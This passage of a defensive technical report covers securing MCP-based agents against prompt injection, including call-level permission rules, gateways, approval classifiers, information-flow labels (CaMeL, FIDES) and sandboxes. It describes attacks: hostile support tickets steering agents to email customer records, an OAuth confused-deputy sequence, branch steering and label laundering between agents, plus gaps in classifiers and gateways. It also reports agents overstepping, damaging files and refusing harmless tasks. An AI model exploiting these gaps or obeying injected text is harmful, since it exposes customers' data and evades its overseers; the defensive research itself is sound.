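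Central control of logins doesn't narrow what an approved agent can do. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an official MCP extension, a company's identity provider decides which clients may reach which servers for which users, according to the login company Descope. The company can cut off an unapproved agent in one place, but an approved support agent still holds the same broad permission to send email.

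### The confused deputy in MCP's security guidance

The reporting agent that emailed customer records for an attacker was a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol guidance works through another case, which needs no LLM at all. It concerns a proxy server, which gives many MCP clients access to an outside service, such as a file store. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A worker logs in through the proxy and agrees that it may use the file store. The file store's authorisation server records this consent in a cookie in the worker's browser.
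2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends the worker a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The worker clicks. The file store's authorisation server sees the cookie and the proxy's usual identifier, so it skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address.
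6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the file store as the worker.

The attack works only when four conditions hold at once. The proxy uses one fixed identifier with the file store for all its clients, it lets new clients register themselves, the file store records consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't request separate consent for each client. A proxy can remove the last condition on its own. Before it forwards a login, it must show the worker the new client's name, the access requested and the address that will receive the code, and it must store the answer for that client only. The July revision deprecated this form of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

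### Token passthrough and token exchange

In token passthrough, a server takes the token it received from a client and forwards it unchanged to another service. If the support company's database server forwards the worker's token to the customer records system behind it, the records system can't distinguish requests from the database server from those sent directly by someone who stole the token. A thief can therefore avoid any limits the database server applies, and the records system's logs may name the wrong source. MCP forbids passthrough. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must use a separate token for any service behind it.

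That separate token can create a new problem if the database server uses one service account with access to every customer, because requests to the records system then no longer identify the worker who made them. A mistake in the database server can expose every customer's records, which makes the server a good target for a confused deputy attack.

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, offers a way around this. The database server sends the worker's token to an authorisation server, which checks it and returns a new one for the records system. The contents might look like this:

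```json
{
  "sub": "worker-17",
  "aud": "https://records.example",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-server",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the worker, and `act` identifies the program now acting for the worker, with the earlier program nested inside it. The records system can therefore apply the worker's access rights and log the whole chain. Under the standard, access decisions depend only on the worker and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information. The method requires every service to trust the authorisation servers involved, which is hard to arrange between companies. A2A also has no field for the chain.

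Token exchange preserves the worker's identity along the chain but doesn't carry the worker's request, so the hostile ticket still succeeds if the worker has access to all customers.

### A rule set for the support agent

The company needs rules on individual calls. It first has to change one tool, because the database server's query tool accepts free text, and a rule can't reliably tell from the text of a query which rows it will return. The company replaces it with `get_customer`, which takes a single customer number. The rules can then be short:

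```text
Facts for this task, from the company's own systems:
  ticket   = 4812
  customer = C-207
  author   = ana@customer.example

1  allow get_ticket    when ticket_id == ticket
2  allow get_customer  when customer_id == customer
3  allow send_email    when to == author, with no other recipients
4  block everything else
```

The three facts come from the login system and the customer's account. If the program took the author's address from the body of the ticket, an attacker could simply write in a different one. Here is what happens when the hostile ticket arrives and the model follows it:

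| Call | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket`, 4812 | Allowed | 1 |
| `get_customer`, every customer number in turn | Allowed for C-207, blocked for the rest | 2, 4 |
| `send_email` to the outside address | Blocked | 4 |
| `send_email` to the ticket's author | Allowed | 3 |

The limit on recipients wouldn't be enough alone. The attacker wrote the ticket, so rule 3 would let the agent send the entire customer list to the attacker's address. Rule 2 prevents this by denying the agent access to other customers' records. The host also has to start each ticket with an empty conversation. Otherwise, records from the previous ticket would still be in the model's context, and the agent could email them to the next ticket's author.

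These rules also block the head of marketing, who has a good reason to send the list to the catalogue firm. The company could add a rule that permits an export if the requester works in marketing and the recipient appears in the register of current contractors. When the firm's contract ends, the program blocks the same call the next day, but only if someone has removed the firm from the register. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a formally verified checker for such rules, points out that a checker can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

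### Rules that a model writes

A general assistant receives too many kinds of request for a company to write rules for each. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM write the rules instead. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A checker applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The LLM writes the initial policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, and here a hostile document could mislead it. An automated solver therefore compares the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

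*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy blocked. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the experiments, 6% of updates were expansions.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office agents. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the team automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% with a fixed initial policy and zero when a person reviewed the rules.

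Newer systems report similar or better results on the same benchmark:

| System | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Change in task success without attacks | Running cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | −3 points | LLM calls to write and update rules |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 points | 1.63 times the run time |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms per check |
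| NOMOS, banking only | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | −8.3 points | Microseconds per check |
| Progent, rerun on banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | −16.7 points | LLM calls to write and update rules |

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the expected tool and change only an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A list of permitted tools does not catch these attacks. The system also has an LLM derive permissions from the request, and it queries a second, isolated LLM when the agent needs a permission that the initial policy lacks.

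*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses rules that people write in advance. Each approved call gets its own signed token, valid for one action on one resource, for a short time and a limited number of uses. An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session only if the new token covers the same action and resource, allows no more uses, expires no later and permits fewer further handovers. The system compares each token with the one it came from, so a courier's agent could hand a task to a subcontractor. The delegation formula in AgentRFC would not permit this. Delegation between independently run agents remains future work.

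AgentCap's result of zero calls for some caution. The researchers froze the rules before the test, but they wrote them using the benchmark's task descriptions, and a company can't read its customers' requests in advance. They ran each condition once and did not test attackers who adapt to the rules. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these targeted only the agent's text, and others used arguments or fields that the policy left unprotected.

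The last two rows of the table come from *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which compares the NOMOS system with the automatic version of Progent. Most of Progent's failures there came from requests that don't name the recipient, such as "pay the bill, like last month", so a policy derived from them can't restrict the recipient. NOMOS enforces a fixed company rule that the agent may pay only people whom the user named or has paid before. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee. The support worker's request to "deal with ticket 4812" doesn't name a recipient either, so fixed rules probably suit that agent better.

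The rules add less protection against known attacks when the model is recent. In the banking test in *aiAuthZ*, which had only 20 cases per condition, two 2026 models had an attack success rate of zero without any defence. The rules still blocked seven calls directed at the attacker, and they will block the same calls if a new attack causes the model to make them.

### Rules against unprompted mistakes

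Rules on calls apply equally when there is no attacker. Yu and colleagues tested customer-service agents that were supposed to follow a written policy, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. When NOMOS checked the airline agent's calls, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so NOMOS didn't reduce violations by stopping the agent from working. For a retail agent, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

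NOMOS uses an LLM to translate a written policy into rules, and many of the initial translations were unusable. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two needed to log in. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules for structural faults of this kind. People make similar mistakes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that their own customer-service policy made `delete_customer` impossible to use, because one rule required a set of permissions that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time. A company should therefore replay ordinary support tickets against its rules before enforcing them.

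### Permissions for servers

MCP servers often have far more access to files and networks than they need. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission lists of Android apps to MCP servers. Each server gets a manifest that lists the resources it may use, and a separate program enforces it. The manifest of an MCP server for email might allow only connections to the company's mail provider.

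The team generated manifests automatically from the code of 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% to be correct without changes. Enforcing the manifests added 0.6 milliseconds on average. Enforcement would contain an email server whose code secretly copied messages elsewhere. It wouldn't stop the hostile ticket, because that server is supposed to send email to outside addresses through the mail provider.

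### The gateway as the point of enforcement

If each host applies the rules itself, the company has to maintain a copy in every application. It can instead place a gateway between its agents and their servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, defines a fixed order of checks for each call:

1. Block the call if the tool is on the deny list.
2. Block it if there is an allow list and the tool isn't on it.
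3. If the tool is marked as sensitive, request approval, and block the call unless the answer is "approved".
4. Block it if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
5. Otherwise, forward it and record the decision.

The lists contain only tool names, so they can't express a rule like "email only to the ticket's author". The approval step can enforce that rule because it also receives the arguments and can call a program instead of a person. The support company would mark `send_email` as sensitive and put its rule set in the approval step.

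The gateway also scans servers' responses for injected commands, passwords and personal data. By default, it blocks the entire response if it finds any. Email addresses count as personal data, so a ticket that included its author's address would never reach the agent. The company would have to adjust this setting immediately.

A gateway must define what happens when it fails. Microsoft's draft requires every component to "deny on error". If the approval program crashes or doesn't answer in time, the email isn't sent. The company loses some service during the fault, but an attacker can't bypass approval by causing one.

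The draft doesn't apply this principle everywhere. An empty allow list permits every tool, so a configuration file that loads without its contents could let agents call any tool. If the database of known software flaws is unreachable, the gateway logs an error but returns an empty list, which a carelessly written program could treat as "no known flaws". If the gateway has no earlier copy of a tool's description, it accepts the current one as the baseline. A description that was poisoned from the start therefore passes the comparison, although a separate scanner may catch it.

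The checks add little time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a file copy through an MCP server at about 2.3 milliseconds, and a plain access list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds. Coverage is a bigger problem, because a gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. Shi and colleagues note that their proxy can't protect tools built into the agent. An agent that can reach a server directly can also bypass any gateway unless network limits prevent it.

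### Human approval as a measured control

Some tool calls fall outside every permission rule, and MCP recommends letting a person refuse them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which ask developers for approval before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled study described in the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a study of coding, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

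The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated system. But independent work has found the same habits on a small scale. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

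Permission prompts can also leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

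Better permission prompts seem to help. When the prompts in *Options, Not Clicks* offered a permission limited to one area, participants chose it 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited permission in the ordinary version. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. The support company would do better to ask about the rare export of customer data, naming the recipient and the number of records, than about every reply to a customer.

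### Classifiers that decide when to ask

Developers of coding agents now use models to review most actions and leave the rest to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Harmless actions such as reading files skip review, as do edits inside the project. A fast classifier gives a one-word verdict on all other actions, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons through the case. A blocked agent may try another approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

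The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool results and none of the agent's explanations. A hostile document therefore can't address it, and the agent can't argue with it. Anthropic has published these error rates, the last two for later versions:

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% | – |
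| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | – | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | – | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety lab Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to unprompted mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Ambiguous requests can make the miss rate much higher. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts in which the system missed 81% of risky actions, many of them file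 edits that skip the classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against its models with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so the test left almost no room for improvement. Automated review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex, where the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.0% to 5.8% with the reviewer on.

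Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 reviewable calls a day, ten of them dangerous, and the company sends every blocked call to a person. If the classifier's error rates were the same as in coding, it would block 0.4% of the harmless calls, or about 40, and miss 17% of the dangerous ones, or about two. Instead of reviewing 10,000 calls a day, a person would review about 48, of which eight would be dangerous. Two misses a day would still be too many if either could leak the customer list.

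The classifier also lacks information that the rules have. Its input includes the worker's request to deal with ticket 4812 and an email to `ana@customer.example`, but not the ticket, so it can't determine whether Ana wrote the ticket. A rule can check this exactly by comparing the address with the customer's account, which takes very little compute. The company should use the classifier for calls that its rules can't decide.

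### Harm within the permitted access

Permissions can't prevent the misuse of access that the task needs. Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the policy, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within least privilege. In the banking tests of NOMOS, the agent never paid the attacker, but in eight of 288 cases it sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed these payments, and the user would still have lost the money.

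The support agent has similar gaps. If the company lets it issue refunds, a customer can get one by falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. The refund still goes to the ticket's author, as the rules require. A cap of ten euros limits the loss but doesn't help the agent decide correctly. If a thief has taken over a customer's account, the login system identifies the thief as the ticket's author, and the agent may send the thief that customer's record. A ticket can also mislead the agent into telling the worker that a refund is due. The worker then issues the refund, although the agent has made no forbidden call.

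Calls that are individually permitted can also cause harm in combination. For example, the customer's record might contain an internal note that the company suspects fraud. The agent is allowed to read the record and to email the ticket's author, so the rules don't stop it from copying the note into its reply. Blocking that email requires a rule about where its text came from.

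## Rules on where untrusted data may go

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels every piece of data with its origin and checks the label before a tool receives the data. Rules on tool calls don't take that origin into account.

### Labels and how they spread

A label can have two parts. The first marks a value as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. The second lists the people who may read it. When a program computes a value *v* from inputs *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the result inherits both parts:

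untrusted(*v*) = untrusted(*v*₁) or … or untrusted(*v*ₙ)

readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*v*ₙ)

One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such labels with two policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. A company can apply the first policy to each argument of an action separately, so that an email's recipient has to be trusted but its text doesn't.

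Suppose a support worker's agent has read ticket 4812 and is about to email the customer list to the address in the ticket:

| Value | Source | Trusted? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's address | Body of the ticket | No | Support staff, the ticket's author |
| Attached customer list | Private database | Yes | Support staff |
| Email that combines them | Both | No | Support staff |

The first policy blocks the email because the recipient's address is untrusted. The second blocks it because the recipient isn't on the support staff. If the attacker asks for the list to be sent to the trusted address registered to their own account, the second policy still blocks the email.

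Labels also keep the agent from leaking the internal fraud note, which only staff may read. A reply based partly on the note inherits that restriction, so the agent can't send it to the customer.

### Why the planning model should not read the ticket

Label propagation is exact in ordinary code but crude in an LLM, because nobody can reliably tell which words in the context influenced an output. The safe rule is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Under that rule, the support agent could not take any action that requires trusted data after reading one ticket. If it had also read the fraud note, it could not send anything to the customer.

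Costa and colleagues measured this effect on the AgentDojo benchmark. With no attack present, adding labels and policies to an ordinary GPT-4o agent reduced the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack. A useful system therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and applies a policy before each tool call.

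If a worker asks the agent to tell the author of ticket 4812 where the parcel is, the privileged model might write this (simplified):

```python
ticket = get_ticket("4812")
order  = quarantined("Which order is this about?", ticket.body)
status = get_order_status(order)
reply  = quarantined("Draft a reply.", ticket.body, status)
send_email(to=ticket.author, body=reply)
```

The interpreter fetches the ticket and stores it in a variable, so the privileged model never reads it. The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't query the database or send email. No step in the program fetches the customer list, and the ticket can't add a step that does.

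The attacker can still influence values, for example through a ticket that leads the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The interpreter would then fetch that order's status, which only staff and the other customer may read. The reply would inherit this restriction, and the policy would block the email to the ticket's author. CaMeL thus relies on the fixed program to protect the choice of actions and on labels to protect the data passed to them.

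The same policies block some honest requests. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a user wants to message Bob, and the program extracts Bob's address from a chat channel. Anyone in the channel could have written that address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the message. For the message to go through, the user would have to supply the address or the company would have to look it up in its own directory.

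The privileged model also has to write code that handles a tool's result before anyone has seen the result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their benchmarks to get reasonable performance. MCP makes output schemas optional, so a company that adopts CaMeL may have to write the schemas for its servers.

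A fixed program can be checked automatically before any tool runs. CaMeLoT translates it into a finite-state model and uses a model checker to test rules about order, such as "no refund before a person approves it". If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the offending sequence of steps and tries again. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL's call-by-call policies can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often such plans occur. CaMeL still has to check reader lists during the run, because they often depend on data that isn't available beforehand.

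### FIDES

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. Before a tool result enters the model's context, FIDES compares the result's label with the context's label. If the result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted and restricts later actions.

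The isolated model's answer can be limited to a type, such as yes or no. A company might let the agent read a yes-or-no answer to "Does this ticket report a missing parcel?" and act on it, because one bit can't contain an instruction. The answer can still be wrong, so it shouldn't be enough to trigger a large refund. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the tests don't show how safe it is to let the agent read them.

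### Simpler patterns

Some agents can separate untrusted text from action without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the most elaborate one.

In the most restrictive pattern, the model only selects from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. A customer-service chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Another pattern fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's text.

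A third pattern suits large collections of documents. A separate model reads each document and returns something harmless, such as whether it is an invoice, and ordinary code combines the answers. A hostile file can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the system treats the other files. The system can also delete the user's text from the context once it is no longer needed. For example, a chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database query, delete the question, and write the reply from the results alone. If the customer had demanded a discount, that demand would no longer be in the context.

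A rougher rule forbids giving any agent the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, access to private data and a way to communicate with outsiders. The support agent has all three, as did the agents in the EchoLeak and GitHub cases. The company could remove the third element by letting the agent draft emails that only a worker can send. The rule is easy to check from a list of an agent's tools, but it targets leaks, so an agent that can't contact outsiders could still delete records by following instructions in a ticket. Connecting agents can also restore the forbidden combination, as when the support agent gained access to the reporting agent's email.

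### Task success, attack success and cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with recent models on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised ones. The table shows their results alongside those for FIDES:

| Defence and benchmark | Model | Task success, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FIDES with policies, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84.3% → 50.0% | 152 → 0 |
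| CaMeL in each agent, MultiAgentDojo | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Same | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |

Task success rates come from runs without attacks. For FIDES, the rate is the simple average of the four environments, and the attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had misclassified. Their paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policies. Its task success is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an undefended agent. The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of 97 tasks, because the undefended model refused many harmless ones, perhaps after recognising the benchmark.

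CaMeL disrupts ordinary tasks much less with the two strongest models, which are better at planning ahead in code. But these models also resisted nearly all of the benchmark's attacks without a defence, so for them CaMeL is mainly useful against attacks that the benchmark lacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this benefit. It tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defence, and found CaMeL the most effective overall. CaMeL also had the largest effect on ordinary tasks for four of the five models.

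The CaMeL rows understate how much the full system reduces task success, because Peters-Gill and colleagues used the fixed programs without data policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policies halves CaMeL's task success in AgentDojo's banking tests. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies on and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The policies blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks, and 22 others failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted.

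*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL has "comparable task performance", but these results don't support that. The comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026) is even less favourable to CaMeL. An adapted version stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. Progent, which applies rules to tool calls but doesn't label data, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. A company that could lose at most a ten-euro refund might reasonably accept the missed attacks in order to complete more tasks.

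Labels themselves take little computation, but the extra model calls can be expensive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports token counts for 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer:

| Setup | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 1.8 million | 13,000 |
| CaMeL | 3.0 million | 456,000 |
| FIDES | 51.7 million | 1.9 million |

The model charges were $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase. Operating a computer also takes many more steps than answering a ticket, so the support company would have to measure its own costs. All of these figures come from research prototypes tested on benchmarks, and a company's live agent would face less predictable requests.

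### Wrong labels and gaps in tracking

The guarantee depends on correct labels. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks. For example, it might mark everything in its own database as trusted, even though customers wrote the delivery notes stored there. An attacker's note would then reach the planning model as trusted text.

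Policies can be wrong too. If the company lists "all customers" as readers of order records, the labels will spread correctly and the agent will still send one customer's order to another. Like a gateway, the interpreter checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to send data without any label check.

Even a careful tracker can miss a flow. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tracking that involves code the program skips. In this adapted example, only staff may know whether a customer is under suspicion:

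```python
clear = True
flagged = True
if record.fraud_suspected:
    clear = False
if clear:
    flagged = False
if flagged:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="Under suspicion")
```

If the company suspects fraud, the first condition sets `clear` to false and marks it as secret. The program therefore skips the line that would change `flagged`. Because CaMeL labels only the variables that the program changes, `flagged` stays public, and the program sends the email. If the company does not suspect fraud, `flagged` becomes false and the program sends no email. The outsider learns the secret in both cases, although no secret label ever reaches the policy check.

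Someone who only writes tickets can't insert this program, because the privileged model doesn't read them. The flaw therefore weakens the guarantee but isn't easy to exploit. CaMeL creates a second leak when it retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. FIDES deliberately doesn't track what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls, which leaves a similar gap.

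Garby and colleagues present a small programming language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs in AgentDojo's banking tests, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without policies. The proof covers only the tracking, so the company still has to choose the right labels and policies.

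### False content in a permitted answer

A correctly labeled text can still be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, and no policy blocks it because the user asked for a summary of untrusted emails.

Labels don't stop a false ticket from misleading the worker into issuing a refund either. But the host can display the label, for instance by marking a claim about a lost parcel as the customer's statement, so the worker knows to check with the courier. A stricter policy could reject all untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't summarise tickets.

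### When the ticket decides the next step

Separation works best when the user's request determines the steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data dependent, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. A worker's request to "deal with ticket 4812" is also data dependent, because the agent has to read the ticket to find out what the customer wants.

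These requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent, because an attacker can add an instruction to text that is already supposed to contain instructions. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the text determined the action itself, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list", and in 43.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details.

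A fixed program can handle some of these tasks if it has a separate branch for each of several outcomes. The quarantined model could sort the ticket into "missing parcel", "change of address", "refund" or "other", and the program would pass anything under "other" to a person. An attacker can still write a ticket that leads to the branch they want, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, so each branch has to be safe even then. The refund branch might check the courier's records and enforce the ten-euro cap.

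This doesn't work for needs that nobody foresaw. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks occurred because the agent discovered a necessary step only after seeing a result, when the program was already fixed. In other cases, a specialised agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different period, and the program continued without adjusting for the difference.

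### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its protection can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents with GPT-5.2. A coordinator used one agent to query a database and another to send messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

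The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. It accounted for every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark.

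They also prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message. The sender's interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result, so that data has to go in the variables, which keep their labels. In the support company's accident with the reporting agent, described earlier, the customer records would have arrived labeled as readable only by support staff, and a policy could have blocked the email.

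Multi-CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 0.2% to zero. It lowered task success by a further 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for GPT-4.1, but did not lower it for Fable 5 on the tasks that model didn't refuse. The gain on this benchmark is small, but an attacker who knows about the weakness could target it.

The method assumes that every agent runs the same kind of interpreter, but a company can arrange this only for its own agents. A2A has no standard labels for trust or permitted readers. If the support agent sends a customer's delivery note to the courier's agent, the support company can't ensure that the note is kept away from the courier's planning model. It can check before sending that the courier is permitted to read the data, and it can treat everything the courier's agent returns as untrusted. Preserving the labels while the courier's agent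 handles the data would require both companies to adopt a shared format and enforce it.

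## Sandboxes and network limits

Permission rules and data labels apply to tool calls, but an MCP server can also read files and open connections without a tool call. This matters most for a local server, which the host starts as a program on the user's machine. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, such a server typically runs with the user's privileges.

Suppose a support worker installs the public-holiday calendar server on a laptop. The server needs only a list of dates, but it can read every file the worker can read, including saved login keys for other systems. It can also change or delete those files, or send them to any address. It could do all this before the model calls any tool, and its MCP messages could still be valid. A gateway wouldn't detect the file access, because opening a file is a request to the operating system rather than an MCP message.

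The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click server installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox. The user can see from the command which program will start, but not what its code does.

### Four levels of isolation

A program reaches files, the network and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls. The table lists four methods in rough order of strength:

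| Method | Shared with the machine | What a flaw in the kernel handling the calls could expose | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, except for blocked calls | The whole machine | Very fast | Good, but the rules need tuning for each program |
| Container | The kernel | The whole machine, including other containers | Fast, but noticeable for very short jobs | Good for most Linux programs |
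| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small set of kernel calls | The sandbox's contents and one tightly restricted process | Fast | Programs that need unusual kernel features fail |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware, the virtual machine software and part of the kernel | The inside of that virtual machine | About 0.1 seconds | Good for most Linux programs, with few virtual devices |

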